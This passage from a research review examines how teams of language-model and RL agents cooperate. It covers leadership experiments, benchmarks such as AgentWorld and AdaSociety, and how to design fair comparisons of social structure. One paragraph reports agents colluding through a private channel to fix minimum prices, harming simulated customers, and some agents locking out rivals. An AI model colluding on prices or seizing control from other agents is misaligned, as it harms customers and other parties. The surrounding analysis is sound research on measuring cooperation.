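Paliskara and colleagues then tried to repair the teams. For the token budget, they added a leader with no jobs of its own. In some runs only the leader could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Claude teams of every size did better with either kind of leader than without one. When the leader was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.

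In the merge queue, the leader may matter less than the ranking. Teams did very well when everyone knew the release manager's priority ranking and a leader announced which piece of work to drop. But Opus 5 agents that knew the ranking and had no leader did about as well. Before they knew the ranking, each had argued for its own user's work, and fewer than half of the pairs of completed changes were merged in order of value.

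In the clinic, teams outperformed the coordinator when given just three plain instructions: insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before the call ends. However, the coordinator's scores come from runs without these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that separate agents are better once everyone knows the procedure.

Shared orders needed something else. An agent would often place the order before it had read what the others wanted. The user's special request had reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had read it in time in only 47% to 67%. House rules against ordering too early helped somewhat. To compare stronger remedies, the researchers reran episodes in which Claude teams had failed:

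| Remedy | Opus 5 honours the request | Sonnet 5 honours the request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Nobody can order with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The plain rerun is an important control because many failures were partly due to bad luck. Putting a leader in charge of the order did no better than the rerun, because a leader that hasn't read its messages makes the same mistake as any other agent.

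### Peers with and without a boss

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes another test of leadership. Groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game together. One prompt told them to form teams, another specified the teams, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad.

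The choice of model mattered much more than the prompt. Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but produced conflicting changes, and most of this work never reached the finished program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes.

The description of this experiment gives the chief executive a title but mentions no special powers. *TeamBench* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually assign such roles in a prompt and don't enforce them with access controls. One agent can then do another's work, so a good team result doesn't show whether the roles mattered.

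Anthropic also tested how groups handle scattered information. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all share favour the wrong option, and the deciding facts are spread among them. A single agent with all the facts is right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, but groups of other Claude models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. These groups mostly relied on the facts everyone already knew. The coordinator in the clinic had a similar advantage over its team, although the agents there often had the facts and failed to act on them.

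### How much of a team's effort counts

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game where they have to cooperate over 25 to 55 rounds. The agents have different roles, so a miner might supply a smelter, who supplies a smith. Each agent sees only its own surroundings, makes one move per round and can send chat messages. Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the 100 main tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. These were small or older models, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do.

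Shu and colleagues also measured how much of a team's effort contributed to its success. They start with the action that completed the task and work backwards, asking a language model at each round which earlier actions made the later ones possible. If C is the set of contributing actions and T the set of all actions, the team's score is

CCE = |C| / |T|,

where CCE stands for causal collaboration effectiveness. In one task, a lumberjack passed logs to a woodworker and a wizard, who used them to craft what the team needed. Twelve of the 27 actions contributed, so the score was 0.44. A human judge agreed with the language model on 69 of 84 such decisions.

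Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.32, and Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of its agents' actions contributed to success. This is misleading because every failed task counts as 0, even if the team did almost everything right and ran out of time. Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of its tasks and averaged 0.61 on those, which gives 0.32 overall. The low average therefore comes more from failed tasks than from wasted effort in successful ones.

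The comparisons between team structures are more useful. All of them used Gemini 3 Flash, apart from the random player:

| Structure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| Team with a plan written by people, no messages | 17.6% |
| Team without messages | 22.9% |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% |
| Ordinary team | 52.0% |
| Team with a coordinator who sees all messages | 60.0% |

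Messages clearly matter, but the smaller differences may not mean much. The ordinary team's score comes from 100 tasks, while percentages such as 5.7 and 22.9 are consistent with a set of 35, the number used in the other comparisons. On those 35 tasks, the ordinary team completed 19 (54.3%). If the coordinator's team played the same ones, it completed 21. The silent team appears to have completed about two fewer tasks with the human plan, and an ordinary team completed three fewer without information about roles.

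Here the single agent did much worse than the team, the opposite of what Paliskara and colleagues found, probably because the tasks differ. A team of ten gets ten moves per round, while a single agent gets one. In the token budget or the food order, extra agents don't help, because the hard part is deciding whose wishes come first. Experiments by Google and MIT also found that the effect of adding agents depends heavily on the task, ranging from an 81% improvement to a 70% drop, according to The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*.

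Newer models may gain less from extra agents in some kinds of work. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares single agents with teams on a coding test, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant only for GPT 6 Sol at medium reasoning effort.

### Is it enforcement that helps?

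Enforceable contracts increased cooperation far more than reputations did, which the players had to interpret. A checkout that stayed locked until agents had read their messages seems to have worked better than house rules. RL agents in AdaSociety benefited from coalitions imposed on them, but seldom from coalitions they had to choose. These results suggest that agents benefit more from explicit, enforced structure than from structure they have to notice or build.

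The case for explicit structure is fairly strong, but enforcement isn't always necessary. Leaders who could only give advice helped with the token budget. The clinic's instructions, which were not enforced, raised success by about 25 percentage points. In CoopEval, repetition also produced a large gain, though it added only the prospect of playing together again.

Explicit structure isn't always enough either. A leader with sole control of the order made no difference, and a written plan didn't help AgentWorld's silent teams. Each remedy that worked gave the agents something they had lacked, such as a ranking of jobs, a reason to share or a message they hadn't read. The silent teams had no way to find out when the plan had gone wrong, and a more detailed plan wouldn't have given them one.

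Some agents also built useful ties without being told how. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which helped them but hurt their imaginary customers. In another experiment, three agents had orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. Older Claude models mostly fought until one locked out the others, or never settled the matter. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, although some locked out their rivals first. In several runs they held a contest between the languages, and the losers accepted the result. So agents seem to be getting better at building structure, at least among copies of one model.

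Enforcement also makes the gain from structure harder to interpret. The locked checkout would help almost any agent that reads its messages, and a mediator cooperates on behalf of whoever delegates to it. In such cases the rules produce part of the gain, and the agents need only accept them. A large gain shows that the structure is good, but it is weaker evidence that the agents understand their ties. Paliskara and colleagues came close to separating the effect of the rules from the agents' understanding with the token budget, where some leaders had sole control and others could only advise. The same test would be easy to run in CoopEval by comparing a binding contract with an identical one that players can break.

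## How to design a fair comparison

Comparing a binding contract with a breakable one is informative only if the players have some reason to take one another into account, and in some multi-agent games they have none. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes a simple case. Two agents run through separate copies of the same maze, and each receives the average of their scores. They get the same reward, as in a team, but neither can help or hinder the other in its maze, so each should play exactly as it would alone.

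### Does it matter who else is playing?

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo examine a game by swapping the other players. Action dependency is how much this changes what an agent does, and reward dependency is how much it changes what the agent earns. If R(u) is the agent's average reward with a set of co-players u, and w(u) is the weight the researcher gives that set, then reward dependency is

RD = Σ w(u)·w(v)·Δ(R(u), R(v)) / Σ w(u)·w(v).

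Both sums run over pairs of different sets, and Δ measures how far apart two rewards are. One option for Δ is |a − b| / (|a| + |b|), which is 0 for equal rewards and 1 if only one of them is zero.

In the earlier example with two carpenters and two miners, if all four share equally, a carpenter that gives every hammer to a miner earns 25 when the other carpenter does the same, but only 15.75 when the other keeps one hammer and its spare material. Its reward dependency across these two cases is (25 − 15.75)/(25 + 15.75), or about 0.23. A carpenter that has no ties and keeps its goods earns 13 in both cases, so its reward dependency is 0.

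However, the generous carpenter's action dependency is 0, because it gives its hammers away no matter who else is playing. So a player can ignore the others even when its income depends on them, as GPT-4's carpenters seem to have done in Negotiation.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also ask whether agents benefit from anticipating one another, for example by earning more together than each earns beside a random player. Finally, a valid test should require social ability and little else. They examined matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma, a predator–prey chase, Pac-Man and robot soccer, and judged none of them valid. The first two are too narrow and have no teammates. In the chase and Pac-Man, scores stop improving once the pursuers reach a modest level of skill. Robot soccer also tests a non-social skill, predicting the path of a ball.

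Badly chosen co-players could reduce action and reward dependency to 0 in every game, while well-chosen ones kept reward dependency in the chase at about 0.46 or higher, whichever agents were under test. Whether a game is social therefore depends partly on the co-players, so researchers have to report which ones they used.

AdaSociety has the same weakness as robot soccer because its scores depend partly on walking and gathering. SocialGrid's pathfinder is one way to reduce this problem.

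### A player that sees only the clock

An easy way to check a game is to enter a player that can't see the others. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) did this in *SMACv2* for the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular RL benchmark in which each agent controls one army unit. They trained two versions of each of two RL methods, MAPPO and QMIX. One version received the usual observations, and the other received only the identity of its unit and the number of steps that had passed.

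The blind policies did worse overall, but on several maps blind MAPPO won as often as the version that received observations of the battle. The blind approach failed to learn a good policy on only four maps. Each map always started with the same units in the same places, so a memorised sequence of moves could win. Ellis and colleagues therefore built a new version with random units and starting positions, in which blind policies no longer succeed.

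The dynamic version of AdaSociety's Social Structure game has a similar flaw, because the groups always change at steps 30 and 60. The right comparison here is a policy that sees the map but not the ties, since a policy that sees only the step number would be too weak to find any wood. If the policy without the ties earns as much reward as one that sees both the map and the ties, players don't need to know their ties to do well. Huang and colleagues don't report running this comparison.

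*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to memory, comparing policies trained with and without it in 37 cooperative scenarios, including versions of Overcooked and Hanabi. Only 43% of the scenarios required memory for a high score, although in principle players in all of them have to infer things they can't currently see.

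Tessera and colleagues also estimated how much one agent's past helps predict another's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past predicts. This is a convenient way to look for influence in recorded games, but it doesn't prove influence, because both agents may be reacting to the same event. Swapping the co-players, as Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest, is slower but avoids this problem.

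Hand-written policies that ignore their partners are also useful, because they show what a player can score without responding to anyone else. In the prisoner's dilemma, *M3-BENCH* (2026) gives 61 points to a player that always defects, 79 to tit-for-tat and 97 to GPT-5.1. A model with 65 points would look fairly social on a scale from 0 to 100, but it would have scored only 4 points more than the player that always defects.

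### Optional help and necessary help

A shared reward doesn't guarantee that agents need one another. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) studies this in a grid world crossed by coloured lasers. A laser kills any agent of a different colour. An agent of the same colour can stand in the beam to block it while a teammate passes, but gets no reward for doing so.

The researchers translated each layout into a logical formula and checked whether a team could win without anyone blocking a beam for a teammate. This separated layouts where help is optional from those where it is necessary. They then trained five RL algorithms and tested them on new layouts. Where teams could win without help, training on 500 layouts instead of one raised the average share of agents that reached an exit from 31% to 81%, and whole teams succeeded in up to 79% of attempts. Where help was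 necessary, at most 29% of agents reached an exit on average, and whole teams succeeded in at most 0.4% of attempts.

Agents earned rewards for individual exits, so a team could score respectably on the second kind of layout without cooperating. Molinghen and colleagues therefore recommend examining agents' behavior as well as their rewards. *Coordination Matters* (2026) gives another reason to examine both, because penalties for poor coordination in one of its experiments changed how agents behaved but hardly changed their return.

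The number of torches made in AdaSociety's Hard task is a good measure of cooperation, because agents need help to make them. But it doesn't reliably show whether agents use their social ties, since a carpenter that gives hammers to everyone, regardless of ties, also makes torches possible.

### How much of the gain do agents capture?

Once a game passes these checks, three scores are enough to measure the gain from structure. Let J be the mean normalised reward of one method, measured with no ties, with the best ties imposed by the researchers, and with ties the agents choose freely. Then

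gain from structure = J(imposed) − J(none)

share captured by choosing = [J(free) − J(none)] / [J(imposed) − J(none)].

The gain measures how well a method plays within a good structure, and the share measures how well it builds one. If the share is 100%, agents that choose their own ties do as well as they would under the best imposed ties. If it is 0, they do no better than they would alone, and if it is negative, they do worse.

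Huang and colleagues' curriculum learner comes closest to having all three scores in Contract. The score for agents without ties is missing, but PPO's score is a rough substitute because PPO's agents seem to have worked alone.

| Task | J(none), from PPO | J(imposed), one group | J(free) | Gain | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.229 | 0.975 | 0.914 | 0.746 | 92% |
| Hard | 0.115 | 0.647 | 0.277 | 0.532 | 30% |

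The result for the Easy task doesn't depend much on the stand-in. Without ties, the curriculum learner might earn more than PPO, because it had practised giving tools away. But even if it earned 0.5, the share would be 87%. The Hard result is more sensitive to the stand-in. If J(none) were 0.2, the share would fall to 17%, and if J(none) were above 0.277, the share would be negative.

The low share on the Hard task could also reflect forgetting, because the imposed and free scores come from different stages of training. Using the same finished policy for all three scores would remove this ambiguity.

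GPT-4's share can't be calculated, because Huang and colleagues ran it in Contract only with free choice. Even if we assume the share is 100%, on the grounds that its agents always formed a single coalition and forcing them into one would have changed nothing, the gain could be close to zero. The share should always appear beside the gain, and it is meaningless when the gain is too small to distinguish from chance.

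Researchers also have to find the best ties before imposing them. If they try ten arrangements and report the highest score, part of that score will be luck. They should use one set of games to choose the arrangement and another to measure J(imposed).

### The same rules and the same controller

All methods should start with the same knowledge of the rules. Otherwise, readers can mistake good instructions for social skill. An RL policy can't read a prompt, but it can receive the recipes, the value of each item and each player's carrying limits as numbers. Alternatively, neither method gets the rules, and the language model gets practice games and a notebook, as in OpenSocialJax.

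Checking that players understood what they were told is also useful. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played contract games and then answered a question about a payoff in the rules. All the answers were correct, so misreading the payoffs is unlikely to explain their choices.

Both methods should also act through the same controller. Otherwise, the difference in their scores includes the value of the code that handled GPT-4's movement. RL policies can choose from GPT-4's menu of four plans, and so can a player that picks plans at random. Huang and colleagues' random agents scored about 0.002 on the Hard task, but they chose single steps rather than whole plans. A random player with the menu would drop hammers fairly often, and we don't know how much it would earn.

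Some agents use ordinary code to make decisions as well as to move. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026), five agents combined fixed economic rules with calls to Claude. If Claude gave no valid answer or the call would have exceeded the budget for calls, a fixed rule made the decision. A good result from such an agent is weak evidence of Claude's ability unless the researchers report how many decisions Claude made and how well the fixed rules do alone. The study did freeze every prompt and rule before evaluation, which prevents researchers from tuning an agent to the evaluation games.

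How a game describes its world can also favour one side. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 110 papers on groups of language-model agents in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* and found that the vast majority represented the environment as text. They argue for environments that assume nothing about how an agent works. AdaSociety comes fairly close because it can present the same state as text or as arrays of numbers.

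Text formats can also make scores hard to interpret. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) set out to check several claims about a six-party negotiation game, including that the game measures cooperation and that models with 8 billion parameters or fewer can't follow its format. If the second claim is right, a small model's low score there isn't evidence that it negotiates badly, so researchers should count invalid replies separately.

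### Examples that don't contain the answer

A worked example in the prompt can give away the solution. GPT-4's prompt for Contract showed all eight players in one coalition, and the GPT-4 agents then formed one coalition every time.

Removing the example would prevent this, but varying it would be more informative. The example could show everyone in one coalition in half of the games and several mixed pairs in the other half. If the agents form coalitions like those in whichever example they saw, they are copying. If they form sensible groups in both cases, the example probably matters little. The examples for work on the map should also include a carpenter that has no partner and keeps its hammer.

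### Telling one carpenter the wrong partner

Comparing games with and without ties can't show whether agents distinguish their partners from other players, because an agent told it has a partner might become generous to everyone. Researchers can test for this by hiding the ties while leaving the rewards unchanged, or by showing an agent false ties. False ties are better for a trained policy, because a missing input may disrupt its behavior for reasons unrelated to partners.

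Suppose the four players form two pairs, each with one carpenter and one miner who share equally. The first carpenter mistakes the other pair's miner for its partner. The second carpenter knows the actual pairs and gives its hammers to its own miner. The table shows what three kinds of first carpenter would earn.

| First carpenter's habit | Income if told the truth | Income if misled | Average of all four if misled |
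|---|---|---|---|
| Gives hammers only to its supposed partner | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Gives half its hammers to each miner | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Keeps one hammer and the spare material | 6.5 | 6.5 | 15.75 |

Only the carpenter that uses its ties loses income when misled. The average income doesn't fall, because the hammers that carpenter gives to the wrong miner are still worth 10 each. Researchers should therefore mislead one agent at a time and measure that agent's own income. If they misled both carpenters in the same way, each pair would receive the other's hammers and everyone would still earn 25.

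This test wouldn't have worked on GPT-4's agents in Contract. In a coalition that contains everybody, there is no wrong partner to name.

### Unfamiliar and mixed partners

Copies of one model may cooperate because they respond alike, and policies trained together may rely on conventions that other agents don't share. Cross-play, which pairs agents from different models or training runs, helps avoid mistaking either for an ability to use social structure. So does Melting Pot's practice of adding background players and scoring only the focal players, the ones being tested. Focal scores are also useful in AdaSociety, because a carpenter that gives its hammers to players outside its group raises the average score for all players but lowers its own group's score.

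The partners should include other developers' models, separately trained RL policies and a few hand-written players. One hand-written player could give tools to anybody, another only to its partner and a third to nobody. Players shouldn't learn which model or policy sits in the other seats, because they may react to the name instead of the behaviour. In the contract games of *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, players didn't see the other side's reasons or which model it was.

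Poor results with strangers can reflect a flaw in the benchmark rather than in the agents. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) treats arbitrary conventions as a sign that the benchmark may be badly designed, because it rewards agents for agreeing on a habit instead of reasoning about what they see. That criticism applies more to a game like Cat & Dog than to AdaSociety, where a hammer is useful to a miner whatever the players have agreed.

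Agents also need to speak or choose in the same order under every method. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes experiments with language-model agents in Mafia, a hidden-role game similar to Werewolf. When all players spoke at the same time, they identified hidden opponents better than silent players did in all nine line-ups, which had 8 to 46 players. When they took turns, most of this advantage disappeared. With 70 players, agents that read eight statements a day did worse than silent ones. In Contract, agents choose their groups in turn and can follow earlier choices, so simultaneous choices might produce quite different coalitions.

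### Prior knowledge and budgets

AdaSociety's paper and code have been public since 2024, so a newer model may have read about the game during training, possibly including the example with the winning coalition. As with the new Overcooked kitchens, testing the model on a changed version of the game is a safer check than quizzing it about the original. The new version could have invented names for the goods, new recipes and a new division of skills.

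One version of the game should make generosity a mistake. If a hammer were worth 10 to a carpenter and 5 to a miner, and carpenters could carry any number, nobody would gain from giving hammers away. An agent that still dropped them would be following a habit or remembering the original game.

Finally, researchers should report the game steps, tokens, hours and money each method used, because a single figure can be misleading. In Contract-Hard, MAPPO and recurrent PPO each took about a million game steps to converge, but MAPPO needed 14.9 hours and recurrent PPO needed 0.74 hours. The curriculum learner took 48.6 hours, compared with 13 minutes for PPO.

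GPT-4 needed no training on the game, but at five seconds per agent per step, eight agents use about 2.2 hours of model time in a game of 200 steps, the length shown in Huang and colleagues' charts for Social Structure. Researchers comparing language models can hold the compute budget constant. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues held prompts, tools and compute constant and changed only how the agents coordinated. When comparing a language model with an RL policy, there is no obviously right way to convert training into model time, so it is better to report the two separately.

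### Should language models have to give up their advantage?

The argument for giving GPT-4 instructions also counts against requiring it and the RL policy to have equal knowledge. Nobody would deploy a language model without telling it the rules, and an RL policy that receives all the recipes as numbers is equally artificial.

The best way to compare a language model with an RL policy is to run two conditions, one where each method gets whatever help suits it and one where both get the same information. If the language model leads by 0.40 in the first condition but only 0.05 in the second, most of its lead came from information the RL policy lacked. If it still leads by 0.35 in the second, that information explains little of the lead, and the model's judgement or general knowledge is a better explanation.

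No comparison can make prior knowledge exactly equal. Invented names can prevent a language model from drawing on prior knowledge of hammers and miners, but not on the general idea that people with different skills should work together.

The objection also matters less for the gain from structure than for the raw score. The gain compares each method with itself, so knowledge that helps equally with and without ties cancels out. But knowledge can still affect the gain. A method that already scores 0.87 without ties can't gain more than 0.13 on a scale that ends at 1, and a method that doesn't know what miners can carry may gain nothing from having one as a partner. Researchers should therefore measure the gain in both conditions too.

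### How many runs?

GPT-4 scored 0.650 ± 0.172 in Contract-Hard over three runs. The published group sizes make sense only if the figures after the ± sign are standard deviations, so the standard error is 0.172/√3, or about 0.099. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the mean, from 0.22 to 1.08. The upper end is above the maximum possible score, and the interval includes the curriculum learner's 0.277. GPT-4's lead is probably real, since it also had a large lead in both Negotiation tasks, but three runs are too few to estimate the size of the lead with much precision.

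The usual formula for the number of runs per method is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / d²,

where σ is the standard deviation and d is the difference to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. With σ = 0.172 and d = 0.1, n is about 46. A difference of 0.2 requires only about 12 runs per method, but a difference of 0.05 requires about 185.

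These figures are rough because three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, σ. For GPT-4, the 95% interval for σ runs from about 0.09 to more than 1. Ten or fifteen pilot runs would give a much better basis for planning.

Comparing the gains of two methods takes more runs, because each gain is a difference between two averages. To detect a difference of 0.1 between the gains, researchers would need about 92 runs of each method with ties and 92 without.

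Using the same maps in every condition reduces the sample size needed, since an easy map tends to raise scores in all of them. If scores on the same map have a correlation of 0.5, the required sample sizes fall by half, from 46 to 23 and from 92 to 46. Tessera and colleagues paired their runs by map and used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. The test requires at least five pairs to reach the 5% level, and three wins in three pairs would happen by chance one time in eight.

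For an RL method, each run has to be a new round of training. A thousand games played by one trained policy give a precise score for that policy but don't show how well a policy from another round of training would score. For a language model with fixed weights and no memory between games, each game can count as a run. The eight agents in a game don't count as eight runs, because they affect one another's scores.

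### Running Contract again

A new version of Contract-Hard can combine these pieces. The closest recent work is probably *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), in which language-model agents negotiate their own agreements in a game with several kinds of resource. It compares agreements written as programs with agreements in ordinary language. Contract's fixed rule of equal sharing is simpler for a comparison with RL, because no method has to write an agreement.

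The new version would still have four carpenters and four miners, but coalitions could have no more than two members. Agents could no longer all join one coalition, so each would have to find a partner with the other set of skills. Random pairing produces four mixed pairs only 23% of the time. Goods would have invented names and recipes, and all methods would choose from the same list of plans.

Each method would play under five conditions:

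| Condition | Ties |
|---|---|
| None | Every agent keeps its own income |
| Imposed | The researchers form four mixed pairs |
| Free | Agents choose their partners in turn |
| Random | The researchers form pairs by lot |
| Misled | As in Imposed, but one agent sees the wrong partner |

The main comparison would be between two current language models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, PPO, and the curriculum learner. Each RL policy should train on a mixture of the first four conditions so that it has to use information about who its partner is. A policy that trains with only one set of ties can adapt to that set without using this information. Three hand-written players would serve as references: one that chooses plans at random, one that gives tools to whoever is nearest, and one that gives tools only to its partner.

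In half of the games, copies of one player would fill all eight seats. In the other half, two carpenters and two miners would be under test, and unfamiliar players from a fixed pool would fill the other four seats. Only the four under test would count towards the score. In the Misled condition, only the misled agent's income would count.

Using the same fifty maps for every condition would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 between two gains if the pilot runs confirm the assumptions about σ and correlation. Each language model would play 500 games with the rules provided and 500 without. Each RL method would need perhaps only ten training runs, because the curriculum learner's scores varied much less than GPT-4's, with a standard deviation of 0.047. Ten runs of 48.6 hours each would take about 20 days on one machine like the one Huang and colleagues used.

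The researchers should decide in advance how to read the results:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Imposed beats None by at least 0.1, and misled agents lose income | The agents use their ties |
| Imposed beats None, but misled agents lose nothing | Having a partner changes how the agents play, but not whom they help |
| Imposed and None differ by less than 0.05 | The agents gain little or nothing from structure, however high both scores are |
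| Free beats Random by at least 0.1 | The agents can pick useful partners |
| Free does no better than Random | The agents can't pick useful partners, even if they play well with the ones they get |

If the gain were between 0.05 and 0.1, the researchers would need to test more maps. To conclude that language models use structure better than RL policies, they would need to show that the language models gain more when both have the same rules, with unfamiliar partners as well as with copies of themselves. If the language models gained more only when they had extra instructions, that would be evidence that the instructions caused the larger gain.

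The hand-written players are run first, because they test the game itself. The player that gives only to its partner should gain from imposed pairs and lose income when misled, while the player that gives to whoever is nearest should do neither. If their results don't differ in this way, the game can't be used to test whether a language model uses its ties.
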